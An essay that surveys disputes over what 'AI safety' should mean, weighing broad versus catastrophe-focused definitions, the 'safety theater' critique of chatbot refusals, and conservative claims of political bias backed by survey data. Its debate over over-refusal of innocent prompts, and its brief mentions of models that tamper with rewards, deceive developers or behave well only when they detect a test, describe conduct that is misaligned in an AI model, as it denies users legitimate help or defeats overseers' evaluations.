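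Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities to show that the broad concept would reduce harm. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and consults experts according to how much they know about preventing it. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harms from future systems. The third considers only projects that use engineering methods. The second and third will automatically pass over some projects that would have prevented a lot of harm, so the first should do better.

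They also think the catastrophic meaning encourages gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run similar experiments on a present-day model, but only one claims that its results will carry over to much more powerful systems. Under this meaning, only that team is doing "AI safety", even though the experiments are equally informative and the claim may be hard to check. In practice, the researchers who make the claim will be those who already accept the catastrophic view. AI companies might also find it convenient to talk about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

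Their practical recommendations follow from this:

- Conferences and journals should publish research on social and catastrophic harms together.
- AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.
- Funders should support good projects even if the applicants never mention catastrophe.
- Researchers should read across the divide. People who study toxic language should follow work on models' internal workings, and people who study deception by AI should learn from research on misinformation.
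- Political discussions of AI safety should include experts on both kinds of harm.

### How much safety research is about extinction

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh support a broad meaning with evidence about what safety researchers publish. They worry that equating AI safety with existential risk drives away researchers who have other motives and misleads the public about what the field does. It may also lead people who doubt predictions of extinction to resist safety measures in general.

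The reviewers searched two large databases of academic publications, Web of Science and Scopus, up to 1 November 2023, and had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates. They found another 117 by tracing work related to 11 influential papers. They then read the titles and abstracts, then the full texts, and dropped papers that stated no clear need for safe AI or dealt only with a very particular application. This left 383 papers for the review.

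The largest group of papers dealt with noisy and unusual data. The second largest dealt with the difficulty of monitoring systems whose workings nobody understands, followed by papers on systems built to the wrong specification and then papers on systems that pursue goals people did not intend. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh reports that only "a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction, and that roughly two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete remedy.

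The count of papers that explicitly mention extinction probably understates how much of the research is relevant to it, because a researcher can work on the risk for years without mentioning it in an abstract. For example, some of the papers on unintended goals are about AI systems that tamper with their own rewards, which people who fear extinction also study.

The review is good evidence that safety research extends well beyond extinction risk, but it doesn't show that safety researchers were already working on discrimination or offensive language, which is the point in dispute. Most of the work it found is about engineering, and its search terms did not include "bias" or "fairness".

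A later comparison suggests that safety and ethics research each leave out topics the other covers. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. One of them labelled each paper by the risks and remedies in its title and abstract. The safety papers lacked methods for understanding and reducing bias, and studies that involved affected people directly, while the ethics papers did not look at monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

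Ethics and safety researchers both worry about misleading benchmarks and about systems that can't explain their outputs, and jailbreaks now appear in the ethics papers too. But their aims can differ even when their topics are similar. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can be held responsible when a system fails, whereas safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

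The two sets of abstracts have also become more alike in wording over the years, mainly because the safety abstracts have come to read more like the ethics ones. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh caution that some of the recent change may come from AI writing tools, which make prose more similar.

None of this refutes Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who are arguing about what the field should include. If anything, they would expect little research on bias in a field that uses a narrow concept of safety.

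### Rights, democracy and ordinary products

In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a short article in *Science*, Lazar and Nelson (2023) were concerned with who was getting money and attention. They wrote that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the trust-and-safety teams that dealt with harms from current systems. The British government had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson thought the technical research agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers.

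Researchers who take a sociotechnical approach study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For the job references, a purely technical test would compare the letters. Sociotechnical researchers might also ask whether managers correct the letters before sending them, and whether a rejected applicant could find out what happened.

Lazar and Nelson, quoted by Albergotti, say years of such research have shown that when nobody restrains digital technology, people use it to gain money and influence, and rights, justice and democracy suffer. They conclude that making advanced AI safe includes reducing the risks to those values. At the time of the Bletchley summit, Vice President Harris similarly called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities (Chen, 2023, *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*).

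Supporters of a broad meaning disagree about its limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count research on the harms of concentrated power as safety research, but not research on whether anyone has a right to hold that power. They cite Lazar's own earlier work as an example of what they exclude.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a broad definition because it would affect which systems governments regulate. Davies and Birtwistle (2023), in *Seizing the 'AI moment'*, published by the institute eight weeks before the summit, asked governments to agree on an "expansive definition of safety" that included four kinds of harm:

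- **Accidental harms**, such as a crash by a self-driving car or discrimination by a program that sifts job applications.
- **Misuse**, such as using a chatbot to produce misinformation.
- **Supply chain harms** from how companies build AI, including poor working conditions, environmental damage and improper use of personal data.
- **Structural harms** to society, such as a few companies gaining too much power.

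Davies and Birtwistle warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would exclude every existing AI system from international rules. They also said there was no need to choose between the different concerns, because testing before release, holding companies accountable and involving the public would help prevent many kinds of harm.

The institute returned to the subject in *Safety first?* (2024), which argues that testing a model can't by itself establish that a product is safe. People who test a new drug have a good idea of how doctors will use it, but people who test a general-purpose model don't know what products other companies will build on it. The institute therefore wanted regulators to test those products in their actual settings and to have the power to block unsafe ones.

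Davies and Birtwistle support their definition by comparing AI with medicines, air travel and food, where "safety" covers everyday dangers as well as disasters. This is a fair objection to reserving the word for extinction. But they also count keeping food affordable as a matter of safety, whereas food safety normally means that food won't make people ill. Albergotti draws the opposite conclusion by comparing AI safety with the work of the American agency responsible for safe workplaces. Nobody expects it to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who lose their jobs and cut carbon emissions as well. Established safety fields are therefore broader than the catastrophic meaning of AI safety but much narrower than "all harm".

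### Does ranking by merit solve the problem of priorities?

The main objection to the broad meaning is that a list of every harm doesn't show which to tackle first. In Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit* (2024), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas called the summit's declaration a "highly unstructured list of concerns" and thought its value might be largely symbolic. Yet in comments published by the University of Oxford (2023), he hoped the declaration amounted to an admission that the existential framing had been too restrictive. Fearnley and Habli likewise see benefits in a wider meaning, but warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word "safety" may become useless in practice.

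Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a field can include many harms without treating them as equally urgent. In their view, funders should rank projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent. Work on catastrophes would then come first only if it would prevent the most harm, and they suspect it would not.

A field can be broad without neglecting catastrophes. Medicine includes both acne and heart attacks, and emergency departments treat the heart attacks first.

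Ranking AI projects is much harder, however. To compare research on biased job references with research on pathogens, a funder has to weigh a fairly certain harm to many applicants against a small and disputed chance of mass death. Experts disagree enormously about such probabilities, and a funder who ranks projects by merit still has to choose whose estimate to use. The old argument about what counts as safety would become an argument about rankings. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation between the camps, describe them as competing for limited funding and attention. They accept in their 2026 paper that some of the disagreements can't be resolved.

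Kasirzadeh gives one reason to think the choice is less stark. Work on present-day AI could build up the knowledge and institutions needed for more dangerous systems, much as early aircraft inspections developed over decades into today's strict rules. This seems plausible for many failures, but aviation improved because investigators could study each crash and change the next aircraft. That would not be possible if the first serious failure of a very powerful system were irreversible.

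The example of the three imaginary communities also has a problem. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the broad community ranks projects by expected harm reduction, but a real one might fund whatever is fashionable or easy to measure. Also, a narrow safety field could concentrate on catastrophes while other people worked on bias under another name, with their own budget, and society as a whole would neglect neither problem.

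The best response is that the separate budget may not appear. If "AI safety" is the label that attracts money and invitations from ministers, people without it lose out, as Lazar and Nelson thought was happening in 2023. That is a strong practical reason to want the label, but it depends on the term's current prestige, and better funding for bias research would solve the problem just as well.

Fearnley and Habli suggest a more modest way for a broad meaning to guide decisions. Companies in the nuclear industry and other dangerous sectors write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. If safety can mean many things, an AI developer writing a safety case has to say which harms it considered, how it reduced them and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. This would help a regulator judge a particular product, though it wouldn't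 show a funder how to divide a budget.

### Disputes about what counts as harm

Ranking by merit is an even weaker answer to the worry about politics. An attendee at a March 2024 meeting of a White House advisory committee on AI told Albergotti that the wider definition grouped content moderation, which is inherently political, with reducing the risk of bioweapons, which is not. Albergotti thought this would expose the work on bioweapons to "toxic political discourse" and make it less likely to succeed.

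Supporters of the broad meaning have a partial answer. Nelson told Albergotti that there was some bipartisan support for action on young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. Kasirzadeh argues that breadth can even make agreement easier, because people who may never agree on the probability of extinction can still agree that self-driving cars should obey speed limits. Extinction is also a controversial subject, and Kasirzadeh fears that practical lawmakers will dismiss it as science fiction.

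The summit gives this some support. In The Conversation, Tasioulas and two co-authors said that "safety" had served as a "politically neutral banner" under which different factions could meet. They then asked how anyone would interpret and prioritise the values in the declaration.

These replies work for fraud and speed limits, where nearly everyone agrees that there is a harm to prevent, but not for the slur joke or the picture of a group of engineers, where people disagree about whether there is any harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say in a footnote that safety research generally assumes that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure it. Somebody therefore has to settle the political question about the engineers before the definition can determine whether changing the picture is safety work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can't easily set such cases aside, because they count "representational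 harms", which concern how AI depicts groups of people, as part of AI safety.

A broad meaning therefore needs an accepted way to decide what counts as harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since proposed five tests for a planned British law on AI, and one of them was who decides what "safe AI" means, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

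## The case for separate names

Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be harmful, so people who fear an AI catastrophe don't have to argue that point. Many of them doubt that their work benefits from sharing a name with disputes about slurs and how AI-generated images depict engineers.

### Extinction and unfair loans

In Albergotti's article, Yudkowsky asks for one name for the project of keeping AI from killing everyone and another for getting banks' AI systems to make fair loans. He thinks "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently".

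Yudkowsky doesn't elaborate, but the two examples differ considerably. A bank that suspects its lending program of bias can compare past decisions about similar applicants, correct the program and compensate the people it wrongly turned down. Nobody could do this after an extinction, so researchers have to find the fault beforehand, in systems that may behave well only because they have detected a test. The disagreements differ too. People can agree on what a bank's records show and still disagree about what would be fair, whereas they agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about how likely it is.

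The complaint was already being made before ChatGPT, in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020). A blogger who worried about these risks found it hard to explain this interest even to other people in machine learning, and admitted confusing safety with "existential safety" in the past. The blogger thought research on problems like the cleaning robot's was worthwhile, but that some of it might not help prevent extinction.

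Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, goes further than Yudkowsky and recommends naming the specific concern: "If you're talking about deepfakes, talk about deepfakes." Following this advice would also split catastrophic-risk research into separately named concerns, since a recipe for a pathogen and a model that deceives its developers are different dangers.

A vague label can mislead people even when no politics is involved. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) finds that researchers use "AI safety" for at least three things: harmful content, jailbreaks, and whether a model with access to tools will commit fraud or leak private information. Someone who saw a Kiswahili test of the third kind might conclude that researchers had evaluated "Kiswahili safety", although the test would not measure hate speech.

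Yudkowsky and Aguirre give a good reason for catastrophic-risk research to have its own name, but it could have one and still count as part of AI safety, just as cardiology and dermatology are part of medicine. Anyone who argues that it should stop being called AI safety also has to show that sharing the label does damage.

### A workplace agency with every job

Albergotti tries to show this, though he doesn't write as someone who expects superintelligence soon. He thinks of present-day AI as automation that is important but not truly intelligent.

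His comparison with the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration is partly about capacity. No agency or profession could prevent workplace injuries and also handle discrimination, retraining, product safety and carbon emissions well. Similarly, he thinks the people who stop criminals from making bioweapons probably shouldn't also be responsible for the ethnic diversity of AI-generated pictures.

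His other worry is political. If one office does both jobs, a legislator who objects to its decisions about pictures may cut its budget, which would also hurt its work on bioweapons, even if the legislator has nothing against that work. The attendee at the White House committee meeting feared that "AI safety" would come to mean what conservatives call "woke AI".

The comparison works partly because the United States has other agencies for other jobs, such as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission for discrimination. If AI safety no longer covered bias and no other body took it up, nobody would be responsible for it. Albergotti's argument is also as much about who does the work as about what to call it. A government could split the work between two offices without changing the name, and it would gain very little by giving a single office two names.

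Catastrophic-risk research is political too, because companies and governments argue about how strictly to regulate advanced models. But no party wants novices to be able to make a pathogen, so this work has less to gain from the association and more to lose. Bias researchers might also benefit from a separation. Kasirzadeh worries that talk of extinction makes lawmakers suspicious of AI safety in general, which could hurt people campaigning for fair hiring.

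### "Safety theater"

Yitz (2022), in *Public-facing Censorship Is Safety Theater, Causing Reputational Damage*, was more concerned about the general public. On 23 September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT came out, Yitz posted the essay on LessWrong, where many people discuss extinction risk.

Yitz's argument begins with an experience that was already common. Somebody tries a company's new model, types a fairly innocent prompt, and gets a warning that they could lose their account if they make more requests like it. The next prompt produces something offensive anyway. Companies described such blocks as safety measures, but Yitz suspected they mainly wanted to avoid liability. Yitz reasoned that if companies really thought a capability was dangerous, they wouldn't release the model, because other people would soon copy it without the restrictions.

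Yitz objects to calling chatbot restrictions "AI safety" because people who know the term only from blocked prompts will dismiss the whole field, including the people trying to prevent extinction. Yitz compares this to "hygiene theater" during the Covid-19 pandemic, which in Yitz's view made people lose trust in public health institutions. Yitz also objects to the restrictions themselves, partly because censors tend to look bad in hindsight, as with the Hays code that once governed Hollywood films. Another of Yitz's objections is that a filter that hides a model's bad answers doesn't change the model, so it can make a system seem safer than it is.

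Yitz wanted companies to admit it when they blocked something for fear of a lawsuit, and wanted separate terms for reducing bias and reducing existential risk.

Yitz's evidence of damage was thin, consisting of five tweets picked more or less at random from a search. In the comments, ChristianKl pointed out that none of them had even 1,000 likes, and Ben Pace didn't think stray remarks on Twitter deserved anyone's attention. niplav replied that you can learn something about public opinion even from a small random sample.

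Daniel Paleka asked which influential people understand both kinds of work, dislike content moderation, sympathise with the work on extinction, and still confuse the two. There can't be many, because anyone who understands both can tell them apart. But Yitz was worried about people who didn't yet understand both, such as politicians and open-source programmers, who might form an opinion of the field from a blocked prompt and never look further.

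ChristianKl also suggested that refusals might help prevent catastrophe, since teaching a model not to draw pornography could show researchers how to control models in general. Another commenter, cata, had heard this argument from a manager on OpenAI's safety team. Rudi C answered that a company could do the research without imposing the results on its customers.

The best reply came from Raemon, who had recently learned that internet companies already used "trust and safety" for dealing with things like pornography and racism. Two established meanings of "safety" had come to overlap, largely by accident, so Raemon thought that people who meant preventing extinction should stop using the word. This accepts most of Yitz's complaint but makes researchers responsible for the change instead of companies. Researchers could rename their own work whenever they liked, but companies had little reason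 to give up a flattering word, as Yitz wanted them to.

Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano, who had helped invent the training method behind it, published a more careful version of the worry in *AI alignment is distinct from its near term applications* (2022). Christiano treats alignment as the technical problem of building systems that try to do what their designers want, separate from the question of what the designers should want. If researchers solved alignment, one company could allow sexual content, another could forbid it, and customers could choose between them.

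Christiano feared that companies would use alignment methods to make extremely inoffensive chatbots, and that people annoyed by them would turn against alignment itself. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at around 10–20%, so he thought it could be very bad if a "vague public conflation" of alignment with corporate policy got in the way of preventing one.

One commenter complained that "alignment" had already come to mean forcing AI to express the correct politics. Christiano replied that honesty and helpfulness were each still a bigger part of the alignment work on ChatGPT. Still, the complaint suggests that a different name can soon pick up the same associations.

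### "Safe" as the wrong goal

Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, objected to the word "safety" for reasons unrelated to content moderation. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), he says he prefers "alignment" because safety is only part of what he wants. His goal is for AI to make the long-term future go extremely well, which requires, among other things, that it not kill everyone. He argues that developers can already build AI systems that won't destroy the world, but that these aren't powerful enough to stop someone else from building one that will. Soares also thinks the word "safety" attracts people who would never accept any risk, however large the benefits.

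His own standard for a "safe" AGI, taken from Yudkowsky, is very low. An AGI can pass even if there is a one-in-two chance that its release will kill over a billion people. He argues that almost all the difficulty lies in meeting this standard with a system powerful enough to be useful, and that a team that managed it could easily reduce the danger much further. He isn't recommending that anyone accept those odds.

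He compares this to a computing procedure that gives the right answer 51% of the time. People usually improve such a procedure by repeating it and taking the majority answer, which will be right about 98% of the time after 10,000 runs if the errors are independent. Nobody can repeat the deployment of a deadly AI in this way, so the comparison supports his claim only loosely.

A commenter objected that safety is an ongoing process with several layers, including monitoring, and not a property of a single system. "Safe" also doesn't normally mean free of risk, since people call air travel safe while knowing that planes occasionally crash. Soares's standard for the word is therefore a little unfair, but it shows how far the word's meanings have diverged. A model could pass or fail his test whether or not it writes slurs.

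### Does a separate name put one group first?

Critics suspect that people who fear extinction want a separate name so they can rank their own concerns first. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, use the term "distraction argument" for the related complaint that attention to unlikely disasters uses up money and talent that could help people AI is already harming, and delays justice for them.

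*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) also blames the companies. In the 1950s, cigarette makers responded to evidence against their product by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril thinks AI companies now protect themselves by flooding the discussion with possible future risks.

Separate names don't determine how much funding each field gets, however. If bias and extinction have separate budgets, anyone can see how much each receives, whereas under a single heading the money for one can shrink unnoticed. It would be unfair for catastrophic-risk researchers to keep the word "safety", because it attracts funding and invitations, but Raemon and Soares were both willing to give it up. They had a reasonable historical claim to it, since even Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who reject the catastrophic meaning, accept that it is as old as the phrase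 "AI safety".

This doesn't answer Kayser-Bril, who objects to the companies' motives and would do so whatever people called the work. And a project named after human extinction will probably always get more attention than one named after fair loans.

### Requests that belong to both

Refusals to help with weapons are harder to classify, because they use content moderation to enforce a judgement about catastrophic risk. If content moderation and catastrophic-risk research have different names, someone has to decide which name covers a refusal to help with a pathogen.

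Overlap of this kind is common and usually does little harm. A delivery driver's crash is both a road accident and a workplace accident, but "road safety" and "workplace safety" are still useful terms. The pathogen case could likewise come under both headings. That would be a problem only if each team assumed the other was dealing with it.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn about researchers dividing up the work, with one side taking fairness and the other alignment, and never discussing how the two fit together. Issues that involve both can then be neglected, and each side may reinvent methods the other already has. But they also see some advantages in staying separate. Researchers can avoid divisive arguments about values and protect their funding from political polarisation, which is close to what Albergotti wanted.

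### A rift older than chatbots

The two groups of researchers were at odds long before chatbots made their work easy to confuse. In June 2016, the same month "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, Kate Crawford published "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" in the New York Times. She called the worry about superintelligence "hand-wringing" and a distraction from the sexism and racism that people were already building into algorithms. Clearer names may not end the hostility if confusion over names didn't cause it. The fields also had different names for years, and this did little to make their researchers curious about each other's work.

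Roytburg and Miller looked at 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. They sorted the papers by keywords. About half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields, so the fields may have more in common than co-authorship suggests.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly ignore each other's work. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had an AI model score more than 3,500 papers on how seriously each dealt with the other field, and checked some of the scores themselves. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Only 32 papers attacked the other field's whole approach, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

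Supporters of separate names can reply that people who collaborate this little already belong to two fields. They can add that most of these researchers know which field they are in, while Yitz and Christiano were worried about outsiders who don't know there are two. But insiders get confused too. In *Alignment and safety part one*, Krueger imagines future historians puzzling over how the safety people wanted to be friends with both the ethicists and the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, yet each group mistook them for members of the other.

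Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, agreed with Christiano that inoffensive chatbots could cause a backlash. But he thought a much bigger cause was the way people who worry about extinction dismiss work on present harms. He called this "overwhelmingly clear", though the direct evidence he gave was conversations with sympathetic outsiders who had felt dismissed. He also argued that work on present harms was useful for preventing catastrophe, since laws written to address discriminatory AI could later slow the release of dangerous systems.

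One commenter on Casper's post thought distance from bias researchers could be an advantage, because the engineers who build advanced AI often see them as "annoying scolds and culture warriors" and might listen more readily to people who clearly weren't among them. Another replied that research labs tend to regard such tactics as vaguely dishonest, and that people should agree with the work on bias they find good and disagree with the rest. Researchers can follow that advice and still use separate names.

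## The case that "safety" is a cover for controlling speech

Some critics on the American right think "AI safety" is mostly a respectable name for controlling what people can say and read, and that talk of extinction helps win support for that control. Unlike people who want separate names for content moderation and catastrophic-risk research, these critics don't think the research deserves protection from disputes about slurs and pictures.

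They make three claims, which they often run together:

- Chatbots have favoured progressive views.
- The people and companies that write speech rules for chatbots also warn of catastrophe.
- The warnings are a pretext for the rules.

The claim that a chatbot is biased and the claim that its developer uses "safety" as a cover need separate evidence. A chatbot that will joke about men but not about women has a double standard, but its developer may still sincerely fear human extinction.

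### "Thought control"

The fullest version of the argument is *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence*, an essay in the online newsletter The Dossier. It says that Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in 2021, raised money by promising guardrails against runaway AI, though such guardrails are almost impossible to quantify. It argues that users instead get "an incredibly sophisticated content moderation system" that reflects Silicon Valley's politics. It adds that nobody voted for Anthropic's constitution, the written principles the company trains its models to follow. The essay predicts that a future progressive government will encourage such companies to go further, until doubts about climate policy or election integrity count as harmful content.

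The essay concedes that some people in the field really do want protection from superintelligence, and says that some of them would halt advanced AI research altogether. But compared with them, a company that only wants strict content moderation and rules that keep out competitors seems moderate.

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made a similar argument in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website. He used an idea from economics called "Baptists and bootleggers", in which Baptists supported Prohibition because they believed alcohol was ruining lives, while bootleggers supported it because they made money selling alcohol illegally. Andreessen thinks most reform movements contain both types and that the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, reformers demanded new rules for banks, and the biggest banks ended up bigger.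 He thinks AI companies that want protection from competition will exploit other people's sincere fears.

Andreessen's worry about speech comes from social media. He accepts that every platform has to block some things, such as child pornography and incitement to violence. But he says that once a company has a system for blocking the worst material, governments and activists never stop asking it to block more. He thinks the stakes are much higher with AI because it is likely to become "the control layer for everything in the world".

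Vice President JD Vance also distinguished protection from censorship in his speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Discussing European rules for internet companies, he said that stopping a predator from reaching a child online is quite different from stopping an adult from reading what a government considers misinformation (transcript in Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025).

A chatbot gives its owner a kind of control that a social network lacks. The technology policy newsletter Out of Control points out that social media companies can only promote or bury what their users post, whereas an AI company can put new material into its chatbot's answers. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said a rogue employee had changed the chatbot's instructions.

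### Have chatbots favoured progressive views?

Most of the critics' evidence supports this claim. Vance mocked image generators that depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers in the First World War as women. Daniel Cochrane's *‘Green Computing’ and Woke AI are Gifts to China* (2025), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, complains of attempts to build "social justice" into AI "under the banner of 'safety'". Cochrane mentions black Nazis, female popes and comparisons of Musk to Hitler. The pictures he and Vance describe resemble those generated by Google's Gemini, and Google admitted that those were a failure.

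Cochrane also cites a 2024 report for the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments, which called for "affirmative action across the AI ecosystem" to represent marginalised groups. He says this is a euphemism for models that censor their outputs. But the quoted words don't mention safety, and could equally be about who gets to build and govern AI. He argues more broadly that slanting a model makes it less truthful, so Western companies that do this give up an advantage over Chinese companies, which have to censor their models.

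The Dossier invites readers to ask a chatbot to question voter ID laws. It also describes a test Musk has promoted, which asks whether the chatbot would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The Dossier says chatbots respond with a lecture, but it gives no transcripts or model versions. Answers vary from run to run, so the claim is hard to check.

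In his 2023 essay, Andreessen attacks speech rules but gives no examples of chatbot answers. MRC Free Speech America (2024), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, quoted him as saying that technology workers "train AI to lie" and that political control of AI could be a million times more dangerous than political control of social media.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide much better evidence in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked five models 200 questions taken from Reddit posts about 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. They then recruited 7,434 Americans, who gave their position on an issue and rated an answer without knowing which model had written it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more approval.

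| Model | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The gap doesn't seem to come from conservatives trusting AI less. When the researchers had GPT write one paragraph for each side, conservatives rated it 0.68 and liberals 0.69. The lean also varied by issue. Most models did better with the conservative side on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Grok's average gap was small, but its gaps on individual issues were large and ran in both directions.

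Other tests give mostly similar results. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play to score eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between +19 and +39, while Grok's average was slightly right of centre but not statistically different from it. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises earlier studies as showing that most leading models lean left, with mixed evidence on Grok.

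Some bias is hard to notice in a single answer. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) tested models with matching requests about subjects on opposite sides of politics, such as Obama and Reagan. GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam it declined to attack the religion as a whole and criticised particular laws and movements instead. It scored 38.0% overall for treating both sides with a similar tone. Among the leading models, Grok 4.1 Fast scored highest, at 47.4%, and the newer Grok 4.3 scored lowest, at 25.2%. The scores measure how evenly a model treats the two sides, not which side it favours. GPT-5.5 also graded the answers, though the paper reports that other graders ranked the models in the same order.

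The lean also depends on the kind of test. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians fill in before elections, and all of them came out to the left of the average member of parliament. He then gave leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote. Most of them agreed more with parties of the centre and centre-right than with parties of the left. Grok rejected 45 of the 48 proposals, whether they were progressive or conservative. But the models may already have known many of the results, since GPT-5.4 sided with the winners 97.9% of the time.

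It isn't clear whether the lean is shrinking. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) compared four models behind ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and found that the newer ones appeared less left-leaning. *Changing Tunes* tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, using 200 political questions, and found that their answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right. But when Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on the Swiss questionnaire, the newer model was further left in six pairs and further right in the other six.

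The critics are right that most leading chatbots have leaned left, including in 2026. But the lean in their answers to ordinary questions was moderate, and much less absurd than generating an image of a black George Washington.

### Did safety training cause the lean?

The critics' case is stronger if the lean comes from safety work, and some of it probably does. In post-training, developers often use a reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings and then scores the chatbot's answers. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) found that publicly available reward models scored left-leaning statements higher than matching right-leaning ones. Earlier research that Barmettler summarises found that models start near the political centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) attributes more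 of the lean to the text that models first learn from, though both stages could contribute.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, because avoiding harm, including everyone, being fair and respecting facts are closer to progressive principles than to right-wing ones. He concludes that researchers who treat the lean as a problem are arguing against alignment. A conservative critic could quote the paper as an admission that alignment makes models lean left.

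"Must" is too strong, because Stray and colleagues' two-paragraph answers won similar approval from both sides. Phan and colleagues also reduced the unevenness by further training a small model on about 1,000 prompts. For half of these, they gave the highest reward to answers that were both useful and midway between a left-leaning example and a right-leaning one. Without the usefulness requirement, a model could score well by hedging. For the other half, they rewarded helpfulness alone. The model's score for even tone rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and it also became more helpful. Neither study measured harmlessness in Hagendorff's sense, but they suggest that developers could remove much of the present lean if they tried.

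The lean also doesn't have to be deliberate. Out of Control defines "woke AI" as a system that somebody has deliberately manipulated to favour a political or cultural view, whether left-wing or right-wing. Google did tune Gemini deliberately. But the models in Barmettler's questionnaire test came from five countries, including China and France, and a model's country of origin didn't predict its position. This is hard to explain as the plan of a few Californian safety researchers. It is more likely that companies around the world train their models on similar text with similar methods.

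### The overlap between speech rules and warnings

The critics are right that some companies do both kinds of work. Anthropic and OpenAI train their chatbots to refuse some requests, and both companies also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. The Dossier cites Anthropic's founding story and constitution as evidence. It could have made a stronger case by pointing out that alignment researchers helped invent the training method behind refusals.

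The other critics offer less support for this claim. Cochrane doesn't mention catastrophe. Vance moves straight from companies that might "censor or control users' thoughts" to established companies that ask for regulation, without naming any. Andreessen says that supporters of "trust and safety" and of "AI alignment" both belong to a narrow American coastal elite. Even if that is true, people from the same cities and universities can want different things.

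In June 2023 Andreessen himself distinguished between the two worries. He called the fear that AI will kill everyone the "first and original" one, and said that concern about hateful or false outputs had branched off from it more recently. He also noted that the "original AI safety people" were unhappy about this. But he wrongly attributed the term "AI alignment" to the people worried about social harms, when researchers worried about superintelligence were already using it.

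Four months later, Andreessen no longer made the distinction. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a list in which he describes "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "sustainability" as names for a single six-decade campaign against technology. Some of the people who work in these fields have long disliked each other's work.

People can fear an AI catastrophe without supporting progressive speech rules. Musk paid for the first big round of AI safety grants in 2015 and is also one of the best-known critics of "woke" AI. Yitz and Christiano, who both worried about extinction, feared that inoffensive chatbots would hurt the reputation of their work.

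### Are the warnings a pretext?

Vance's suspicion is mainly about money. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should ask whether the regulations would benefit the public or the incumbent. This is a sensible question to ask of any industry. He didn't say that the dangers were invented, and he ended by saying that concerns about safety don't all "go out the window".

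In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's "AI czar", responded to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of advanced AI. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry makes regulation serve its own interests. Soon afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Sacks wrote that the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states".

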